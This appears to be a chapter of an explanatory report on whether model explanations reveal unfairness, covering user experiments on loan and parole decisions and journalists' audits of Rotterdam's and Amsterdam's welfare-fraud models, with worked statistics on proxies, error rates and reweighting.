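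One interview participant with machine-learning experience noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were Canadian and concluded that the model would be "biased towards the Canadian students". Another wanted equal numbers of men and women in the data. But a group's share of the data does not show whether a model will favour it, and a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have labels that are wrong more often for women.

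Of the 27 participants, 21 said the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Six thought the explanations insufficient, and three of those six, all with machine-learning experience, also asked for the factors behind the decisions. Five participants said they trusted a system more just because its makers had provided an explanation.

### When the unfairness runs through a proxy

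Race was visible in all of Dodge and colleagues' explanations. Many real models do not receive the protected attribute but produce a gap between groups through proxies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether readers also notice gaps that arise this way.

The researchers took about 14,000 loans from Prosper, a lending website, and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that women repaid late more often. They trained some models with gender as an input and others with the borrower's university instead. Some of the universities were women's colleges. The 350 participants in the analysis each judged 20 applicants with the help of one model. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the outcome gap was the same whether the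 model used gender or university.

Some participants also saw a bar chart of how each of the applicant's features contributed to the prediction. This is a local explanation, but the bar for gender or university showed the model's weight for that feature, the same number that a global list would contain.

The next table shows what changed when participants saw the charts, before the researchers had mentioned fairness.

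| Effect of adding explanations | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| That share divided by the share for men | −0.13 | −0.10 |

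Participants recognised that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed a women's college instead, although the model treated women no better in that case. Some participants accepted the model's rating of the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

More troubling, the last two rows show that explanations made participants' own decisions less favourable to women in both conditions, even where they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped participants to rationalise the model's predictions. Participants still made fairer decisions than the model alone, but the charts reduced that advantage.

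Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the university condition which colleges had mostly female students. Among people who saw the charts and were told both facts, ratings of the model's fairness fell by 0.66 and the share of women they expected to repay on time rose by 10 points. This mostly undid the harm from the charts, but their decisions were not significantly fairer to women than those of people who had seen neither charts nor warnings. One participant who had been told only about the bias suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but wrote, "don't quite know how to discern that from these charts".

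Other experiments support the distinction between noticing unfairness and correcting it. Goyal and colleagues report that Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) found that people judged a model to be less fair when its explanations highlighted protected features. When people rated the model as less fair, they overrode its recommendations more often, but some of those overrides made the final decisions less fair. In a study of bidding for rental housing, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) found that explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they no longer had the model's help.

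### Putting the bias on the chart

A more direct approach is to measure the model's bias and show people the result. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who made hypothetical parole decisions based on the Broward County records. A line on a chart marked the size and direction of the model's racial bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it. A short video explained how to read the chart.

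Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, which the researchers regard as a high degree of understanding. Yet participants got the direction wrong or missed it in two answers out of five even though the chart showed it directly, and readers of a list of feature weights have to infer much more.

Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made people's decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white candidates, regardless of direction. The average gap was 40 percentage points when people decided alone, 20 with the software's recommendations and 17 with the charts as well.

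The number of decisions probably explains much of this fall. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a rate based on fewer cases varies more by chance. When deciding alone, each person saw only two Black and two white candidates who had not reoffended. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would, without racial bias, have an average gap of about 38 points over 8 decisions, 27 over 16 and 20 over 32. These gaps shrink in much the same way as the participants' did, although the researchers had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers did not matter. The software's recommendations and bias figures were also artificial, so the charts did not describe a real model.

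### Detecting bias or reacting to a word

Both of Dodge and colleagues' models used race as a feature, but people rated the corrected model higher. At least some of them therefore paid attention to what the explanation showed about race, not just to its presence on the list. They detected only the direct use of race, and the result depended on readers who objected to that use.

The loan experiment shows how limited readers' ability to spot bias is. Participants faced the same gap between women and men in both conditions, but the charts helped them recognise it only when the word "gender" appeared. They were judging the model by the features it used rather than by how it treated the two groups.

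None of these experiments included a model that uses a protected attribute to make its results more equal, as Achterhold and colleagues' adjustment of the Austrian score did. Readers who judge by whether sex appears in the formula would probably prefer a version without it, even if that version made more mistakes about women.

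## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: what each disclosure revealed

The people in those experiments could judge a model only by the explanation researchers gave them, but journalists were able to test Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model themselves. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining its parts. It first got a ranked list of the model's features, and the city later released the trained model and summaries of the training data.

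Outsiders rarely get this much access. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the newsroom made over 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. The city handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that American agencies regularly cite trade secrets to refuse such requests, and that the public doesn't know which features many systems use.

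### How the model ranked people

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a model, originally from the consulting firm Accenture, to help decide whose benefits to re-examine. The model took 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history and Dutch skills, and gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1. People in the riskiest tenth could be investigated, and the city typically called in 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year.

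The city plays down what re-examination meant for welfare recipients. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, describes a re-examination as a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and says most of the problems it uncovers are mistakes. But Lighthouse Reports found that some people had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes, and that people had lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

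Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine that combined 500 small decision trees. Each tree contained up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person's features, and the answers led to a number. The software built the trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones made. The model then added up the numbers from all the trees and rescaled the total to get the person's score.

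Unlike the Austrian formula, this model has no single weight for sex. Its decision trees can send women and men down different branches, where different factors affect their scores. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, explains that a tree might use data on children for women but on language skills for men. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

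The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The label recorded whether investigators had found a violation but did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

### A ranking without directions

The first release contained the model's training code, a list of its features with their importance scores, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* acknowledges that the newsroom could carry out only a partial audit without the training data.

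*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of an importance list that a city alderman published in 2021. The scores are relative to age, which has a score of 100.

| Feature | Rank of 315 | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 100.00 |
| Days since the city set a Dutch-language requirement | 11 | 15.15 |
| Mother's age at the birth of her first child | 16 | 11.17 |
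| Number of children | 17 | 10.85 |
| Sex | 19 | 9.90 |
| Whether the person has met the language requirement | 44 | 4.18 |
| Spoken Dutch | 49 | 3.84 |

Age was the most important feature, with nearly three times the importance score of the next one. The list also showed that sex was an input. But importance scores for this kind of model usually measure how much the questions about a feature improved the fit to the training data. Like permutation importance, they don't show the direction of a feature's effect, so a reader couldn't tell whether being young or being a woman raised a person's risk score.

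Van Schie and colleagues nonetheless use the list to describe the person the city considered most likely to commit fraud: a woman with a migration background who became a mother young and has more children than average. The later tests support much of this profile, but it doesn't follow from the scores, because they would be the same if having children lowered the risk. They make a stronger argument when they point out that anyone can study a model's features, and the history of the institution that chose them, before the model goes into service. This can at least identify the features that most need testing.

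In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy was a proxy that could bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions against this.

The list also makes language look less important than it was. About 20 features concerned a person's Dutch, such as speaking, writing or appointments about the language requirement. When several features carry much the same information, the trees can use any of them, so the importance score is divided among them. Twenty features with a score of 4 each would add up to 80, but none would rank near the top.

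The other documents in the first release described the model's accuracy. The city's evaluation found it 50% better at finding violations than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. Still, random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so a model that did 50% better would be right about only a third of the time. The evaluations did not break down accuracy by group.

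The code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed it had never used the script, but said it had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented.

### The histograms and the rows behind them

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons. Instead, it sent a web page with a histogram of each feature, showing how many people had each value. In the page's source code, the journalists found the rows of data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city had included them by accident. It later said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

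An age histogram alone shows that young people were underrepresented in the dataset. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880, because this age group made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients.

The shortage of people under 27 in the training data matters because age was the most important feature, and the tests described below showed that younger people got higher scores. The Pulitzer Center article argues that the sample was so small that it was "effectively useless". Even in a random sample of 52 people from a group with a true violation rate of 50%, the recorded rate could easily fall anywhere from 36% to 64%. The model therefore had little basis for its scores for people under 27. But the shortage can't fully explain the link between age and scores, because Lighthouse Reports also found that scores kept falling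 with age when it compared ages ten years apart, and the data contained thousands of older people.

Internal documents revealed a second mismatch. About half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% of those the city had investigated at random. The city had evidently found many of its training cases through methods more likely than random selection to uncover violations.

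An inflated violation rate could be unfair to a group if it is inflated more for that group than for others. Equal inflation would make everyone's scores too high but hardly change their order, which determined whom the city called in. The inflation could be unequal if the city found women and men, or migrants and non-migrants, in different ways.

### How the choice of cases can bias the labels

Lighthouse Reports says the training cases came from random checks, anonymous tip-offs and themed investigations of a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city's list leaves out tip-offs and includes people selected by earlier versions of the model. The city refused to say which people came from which source.

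The share of investigations that find violations varies widely by type of investigation. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, a set of answers to councillors, reports that in 2022 the city confirmed violations in 29% of cases that began with a tip from a resident and 47% of those that began with a report from a colleague or another agency. Re-examinations, for which the city was then choosing people at random, found violations in only 13.8% of cases.

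Suppose women and men break the rules equally often, and each type of investigation finds violations at the same rate in both groups. If 80% of the men in the training data came from random checks and 20% from residents' tips, their violation rate would be about 17%, based on the 2022 rates. If the proportions were reversed for women, their rate would be about 26%. A model trained on these data would learn to score women as riskier, even though every label was correct and the groups differed only in how the city selected people to investigate.

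These figures date from after the model was suspended, and the split between women and men is invented, so the example shows how the bias could arise rather than how large it was. A summary of the training data could reveal the bias only if the city had recorded how it found each person and broken down the labels by that method.

Using the model's own selections as training data adds another risk. The city retrained the model every year. If investigators checked mainly young mothers because of one version's selections, the training data for the next version would contain many more recorded violations by young mothers and few by people nobody had checked.

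### Everyone a man, then everyone a woman

With the model file, the journalists could enter any profile and see its score. They used the accidentally released rows as realistic starting profiles and ran two comparisons for each feature.

In the simple comparison, the journalists tested for an outcome gap by scoring everyone in the training data, with the rows unchanged, and comparing the shares of women and men above the high-risk threshold. They set the threshold so that 10% of all the people in the data exceeded it.

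The controlled comparison tested for direct use, and worked like this for sex:

1. Make two copies of the training data.
2. Change everyone in the first copy to a man and everyone in the second to a woman, leaving their other features alone.
3. Run the model on both copies, so that each person has a score as a man and a score as a woman.
4. Compare the two scores for each person, the average scores of the two copies and the share of each copy above the threshold.

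In the notation used earlier, where f is the model and x is a person's other features, the two comparisons of average scores are:

simple gap = average of f(x, woman) over the women − average of f(x, man) over the men

controlled gap = average of f(x, woman) − f(x, man) over everyone

The average score of each copy is a partial dependence value for sex. Comparing each person's two scores also reveals any direct use of sex that cancels out in the averages.

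The table gives the main results. Lighthouse Reports gave some as scores and others as the share of people flagged, meaning those who scored above the threshold.

| Trait | Simple comparison | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Flagged almost 1.7 times as often as the average person | With one child, flagged 1.09 times as often as the average person |
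| Not having met the language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who met it 720 days earlier |
| Poor rather than strong Dutch, on all the relevant features | Not reported | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
| Age | Younger people score higher | Average score varies by 0.109, from 0.45 to 0.559 |

The average penalty for being a woman is small, but it affected who crossed the threshold for being flagged. Lighthouse Reports found, apparently in the controlled comparison, that women were flagged 1.13 times as often as the average person and men 0.90 times as often, which makes women 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

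The effect on one person can be larger. In the Pulitzer Center article, a typical 30-year-old man is 16,815th in a ranking of 30,000 people, where a higher number means a higher risk. Changing his sex moves him 4,542 places closer to investigation. Most scores lie close together near the middle, so a modest change in score can move someone past thousands of others. These places are approximate because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the ranking from the average and spread of the city's real scores.

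### Why the gap for women grew

The controlled gap between women and men was almost twice the simple one. As in the Austrian example, the direct penalty and the groups' other features had opposite effects on the gap. Being a woman added nearly 0.02 to the average score, but the other features of women in the data lowered their scores relative to men's by about 0.01, leaving a simple gap of 0.01. Lighthouse Reports suggested that women might have had better Dutch, but did not establish which features were responsible.

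The journalists also ran the tests on synthetic data, records of invented people generated to resemble the real ones. On this data, the simple comparison reversed, with men slightly more likely to be flagged, but the controlled comparison still showed a clear penalty for women. Someone who compared only how often the model flagged women and men could have concluded that it was biased against men.

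For parents, the controlled effect was much smaller than the simple one. Being a parent had little effect in itself, and most of the gap came from features that tend to go with it, such as having been in a relationship. Parents were still flagged much more often. The controlled test may also understate the effect of having children, because it changed only whether someone was a parent and how many children they had. It held constant the mother's age at her first birth, which the model also used and which has no meaning for someone without children.

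The language result shows why related features need testing together. Sex ranked 19th on the importance list and spoken Dutch only 49th, but when the journalists changed all the language features at once, poor Dutch raised the risk score much more than being a woman did.

Race and ethnicity were not among the 315 features, so nobody could test them directly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers that selecting people as high-risk by language indirectly discriminates by origin. Rotterdam would not release its own figures on recipients' backgrounds, but Lighthouse Reports says that nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits and people with a Western one 9%. Recipients with poor Dutch therefore probably belong mostly to the first group.

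The proxy is imperfect, though. The city notes that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy, and Turkish speakers were under-represented among those flagged. The results are strong evidence of a penalty for poor Dutch, but they don't show how large the gap is for any ethnic group.

Changing one trait at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. The journalists therefore made everyone in one copy of the data a migrant mother and everyone in another a single Dutch man. The model flagged more than 26% of the migrant mothers, over five times the share of the men.

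### People who could not exist

Like permutation importance and partial dependence, a controlled comparison can create combinations of features that no real person could have. If the analyst changes whether someone is a parent but leaves the number of children at zero, the model scores a parent without children. It still produces a number, but it learned its scores from people with other combinations of features. The average difference between the two copies then mixes the real effect of the trait with arbitrary results, which can raise or lower it.

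Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 links between features in the city's code and data. It changed linked features together, for example by setting the number of children to at least one whenever it made someone a parent. The city had also split a person's district into nine yes-or-no features, so the journalists changed all nine at once so that no one was listed in two districts.

These rules remove contradictions, but not unlikely combinations such as a person over 60 with a small child. The synthetic data have the same problem, because the journalists changed the invented people in the same way. But most of the results held up on the synthetic data, so they didn't depend on using the same people on whom the city had trained the model. The tests for sex are probably the most reliable, because a person's sex has fewer necessary links to the other features than parenthood or language does.

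### What stayed hidden without the labels

The accidentally released rows included people's features but not their labels. The journalists could therefore measure how often the model flagged women and men, but not how often it was wrong about them.

The city refused to provide the labels. It is possible that women or people with poor Dutch did have more violations, particularly since a violation could be a mistake on a complicated form. In that case, some of the outcome gap would reflect a real difference in the recorded outcome. It is also possible that the model flagged blameless women far more often than blameless men. (Lighthouse Reports later obtained error counts by group for a similar model in Amsterdam.)

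Labels for the training data would have been of limited use, because they came from the same uneven mix of investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that a proper test would use people the city had chosen at random.

The lack of real labels still limits research on the case. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) trained similar models on the synthetic data and reduced the differences between groups by reweighting the data, among other methods. Without real labels, Versluis could not measure whether the adjusted models would have found fewer violations.

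### The city's response and its plans for a successor

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of features four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and it conceded that no version could be completely free of bias. It also agreed that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. Its position had changed markedly since 2021, when, according to the Pulitzer Center article, the alderman Richard Moti insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output".

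By then the city was working on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) sets out a plan to address several of the old model's faults. The developers would train the new model only on people chosen at random, so that past tip-offs and themed investigations could not distort it. They would use a method simple enough for staff to explain each person's score. They would also drop any feature whose correlation with a protected attribute was 0.3 or more, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. To check for links with ethnic origin, they would use the population register.

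Checking features one at a time, like reading the importance list row by row, can miss their combined effect. Twenty features could each have a correlation of 0.2 with ethnic origin and together predict it quite accurately. Ceccon and colleagues' test would be a better check because it measures the combined strength of all the proxies.

The plan's final test is harder to evade because it is based on the results. If 40% of welfare recipients are women, 40% of the people selected must be women, and the same applies to every other protected ground. This test requires equal selection rates, so it would catch a proxy that the earlier check missed. It would also rule out any gap in selection rates that came from a real difference in violations, even though the plan required the model to find at least slightly more violations than random selection.

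Not everyone would apply this rule to age. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report the advice of an independent committee that considered Rotterdam's features one by one. The committee accepted age and missed appointments as grounds for selecting people, and rejected sex, neighbourhood, low literacy and number of children. The city's plan, however, treats age as a protected ground and would not let the model select young people more often than others. The committee also considered Rotterdam's old model too complex to explain, and recommended combining any model with random checks and experts' selections to break the feedback loop.

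The city never carried out its plan. It paused development in 2023 and confirmed to councillors in 2024 that the use of a risk model for re-examinations was still on hold.

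## Amsterdam's welfare model: no protected features and still a gap

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model meant to choose which new benefit applications to investigate. The city wanted to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch systems. The model did not receive applicants' sex, nationality or age, and it was a type of model that people can read in full. The city also let journalists measure how often the model was wrong about each group, which Rotterdam had refused to allow.

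Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists had to trust the city, and city staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier figures, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering.

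### A model that people can read in full

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each feature:

log-odds of "worth investigating" = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each f is a curve that the software learns from past cases. For example, the curve for the number of addresses an applicant has on file shows how much each number adds to or subtracts from the score. The curve might stay flat for one or two addresses and then climb, which a single weight cannot represent.

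The software builds the curves from many small decision trees. Rotterdam's trees each combined different features, but here each tree uses only one, so all the trees for addresses add up to a single curve. The method can also include terms for selected pairs of features, which analysts draw as coloured grids. Together, the curves and grids show the entire explainable boosting machine, so this global explanation leaves nothing out, unlike an importance list.

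Suppose the starting value is −0.2. An applicant's addresses add 0.5, their assets subtract 0.1, an earlier period on benefits adds 0.2 and the other features add nothing. The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a risk score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, so it would flag this one.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists these three kinds of information among the 15 features. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, adds income, home address and housing situation. The developers left out postcodes because they can reveal ethnic origin. They also dropped year of birth after a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected, though the council still wanted the whole project stopped.

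*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, May 2022) shows the city's reasoning. It says that biases often arise because a model bases its decisions on sensitive information such as age or gender. That same month, the city's analysts ran their first test of Smart Check and found a large bias against migrants.

### Who received the wrong flags

The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. For the test, it ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the investigators decided the application had not been worth investigating.

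| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows favour Dutch applicants, but the last one favours non-Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often right. All four can be true because the groups had different base rates. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "worth investigating". Out of every 100 applicants in each group, the numbers were roughly these:

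| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 35 | 21 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 18 | 14 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 24 | 26 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 23 | 39 |

The model flagged 18 of the 41 non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, and 14 of the 53 Dutch applicants who were not. But it also correctly flagged 35 non-Dutch applicants and only 21 Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of its flags were wrong for the non-Dutch group.

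The general relationship is:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (worth investigating ÷ not worth investigating) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 1.35, or 2.0 right flags for each wrong one. For Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 1.72, or about 1.5. The second number in each product measures how well the model separated the two kinds of application, and it was lower for non-Dutch applicants. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often only because a larger share of those applicants had the label.

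That label is open to question. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective judgement. Investigators also rechecked the applications that the model flagged, so they had more chances to find problems among the non-Dutch. Both base rates are far above the roughly 7% of benefit recipients whom caseworkers normally flagged, so the tested applications may not have been typical.

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (the second row of the first table), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

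The gap is smaller on the city's measure because it also counts people who could not have been wrongly flagged, and the non-Dutch group had more of them. Even if the city had equalized its measure at 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

The test also showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way and found that their mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

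### Reweighting the training data

To save the project, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a case with a larger weight contributes more to that total. The city changed the weights in these directions:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Higher | Lower |
| Not worth investigating | Lower | Higher |

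Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them with the label "worth investigating", and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with the label. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each of the four combinations of group and label would contain 50 people. A common version of the method divides this expected number by the actual one. Each of the 40 Western applicants with the label gets a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and each of the 60 non-Western ones gets 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. Western applicants without the label get about 0.83, and non-Western applicants without it get 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group has the label.

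Reweighting the training data can affect a model that never receives nationality. If having many addresses is more common among non-Western applicants, the weighting removes part of the link between addresses and the label, and the model's curve for addresses becomes flatter. The developers use nationality to set the weights, but the finished model still gives the same score to any two people with the same 15 features.

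The method worked by the city's measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

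Other gaps grew, including one in how often flags were wrong. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and this difference increased substantially. Lighthouse Reports says that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. This is slightly too strong, since a more accurate model could narrow both gaps at once. But reweighting gives the model no new information, so it was unlikely to avoid the trade-off.

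The original model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the results by nationality does not protect smaller groups within each nationality, such as migrant women.

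### The reversal in the 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

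The City of Amsterdam gives a different account on its research platform, saying that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance but may be compatible on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. That difference could plausibly arise by chance.

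Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more cases worth investigating than the real applications did. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why its mistakes moved from one group to another.

The possible explanations are all conjecture. The new applicants may have differed less by nationality than past cases did, so the weights overcorrected. Or the model may have flagged both groups at similar rates while fewer Dutch applicants had real problems, which would make more of the flags on Dutch applicants wrong. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help distinguish these explanations. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the weights would not be the cause.

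Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The work returned to the caseworkers, whose mistakes had also affected women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to the caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process.

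### Why leaving out nationality did not close the gap

The original model could not use nationality directly, yet it flagged non-Dutch applicants 18 percentage points more often. As with the Austrian score, the difference between two groups' average scores has two parts:

gap = γ + R

Here γ is the amount the model adds to the score for belonging to the group, and R is everything the other features contribute. In Smart Check, R is the combined effect of the 15 curves, though Lighthouse Reports did not trace the gap to particular curves.

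Removing the protected attribute sets γ to zero and leaves a gap of R. The gap disappears only if γ = −R, so unless R is zero, the model must use the attribute to produce equal average scores. Low importance for a protected attribute is therefore neither sufficient for equal outcomes, because R can remain, nor necessary, because a large γ can cancel a large R.

Deck and colleagues make the same point about importance scores and group fairness in general. They reason that other features can carry the same information as the protected attribute, and that groups can have different base rates. They add that SHAP and LIME, another popular method for explaining single predictions, do not account for correlations between features. A developer can exploit this. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024) cites an experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues altered a model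 so that its sensitive feature received a low importance score, and found that the model was still unfair.

The belief that a low score proves fairness is one of many that Deck and colleagues found in the research literature. They narrowed 1,003 records published since 2016 to 122 articles, then found another 53 by following citations, for a total of 175. The table lists the seven typical claims, each with an objection from other researchers.

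| Claim: explanations… | An objection |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness in general | A decision can be fully open to inspection and still be unfair |
| let people report on a model's fairness | Many explanation tools lack features needed to detect bias |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | LIME cannot detect problems with biased data |
| let people reduce unfairness | They may lead only to models that ignore protected attributes |
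| inform people's judgement of fairness | Companies can use misleading explanations to hide unfairness |
| make people see a system as fairer | People's ratings can fall once they understand that the results are biased |
| let people apply their own idea of fairness | People may accept wrong recommendations or override correct ones |

Smart Check mainly tests the second and fourth claims. Its explanation was complete and correctly showed that nationality was not an input, but the city found the bias only when it counted wrong flags by group. Reducing the bias also required information about nationality that the curves did not contain. Deck and colleagues still regard explanations as one tool among many for fairness.

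### Fair treatment and fair results

Because Smart Check left out protected attributes, two people who gave the same 15 answers always received the same score, whatever their nationality. This is a reason to leave such attributes out, whether or not doing so makes rates equal. Many people think a government owes its residents at least this equal treatment, and that adding points for being foreign would be wrong even if it made the totals more equal. Deck and colleagues quote researchers who define a fair algorithm as one that does not explicitly use protected features.

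Wang and colleagues agree that the process matters as well as the results. They cite research showing that people are more willing to support an unfair outcome if they feel the process was fair. They define a fair process as similar reasoning about similar people in different groups, not as leaving features out. To measure it, they match each person with the most similar person in the other group and compare the two groups' SHAP values. By this standard, a model can use a sensitive feature and still have a fair process.

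The argument for leaving out protected attributes is weaker when the other features reflect past injustice. Deck and colleagues cite the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that ignoring these attributes assumes that differences between groups come from people's own choices. That assumption is doubtful for a feature such as the number of addresses. Someone may have moved often because landlords kept turning them away, and a model that treats all frequent movers alike would pass on the landlords' discrimination.

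In some cases, using the protected attribute may be fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from standardized tests. Some students can afford tutoring and resits, so the same score may indicate less ability in a wealthy group than in a poor one. A model can learn this difference if it is given group membership. Otherwise it has to treat equal scores alike and will underrate the poorer students. Similarly, abusive wording differs with the group it targets, so language models that take this into account can detect hate speech more accurately and fairly.

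This argument requires evidence that a feature means something different for different groups, and labels good enough to show it. Amsterdam's labels were too uncertain for that, and giving the model nationality as an input would have brought back the direct use the city wanted to avoid. Reweighting was a compromise, since it used nationality during training but not to score anyone. People who gave the same answers were still guaranteed the same score, but the pilot showed that the equal error shares might not last.

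### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, as Amsterdam did voluntarily. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a successor to Smart Check would probably be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the duty. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when Rotterdam retrained its model on people whom earlier versions had selected.

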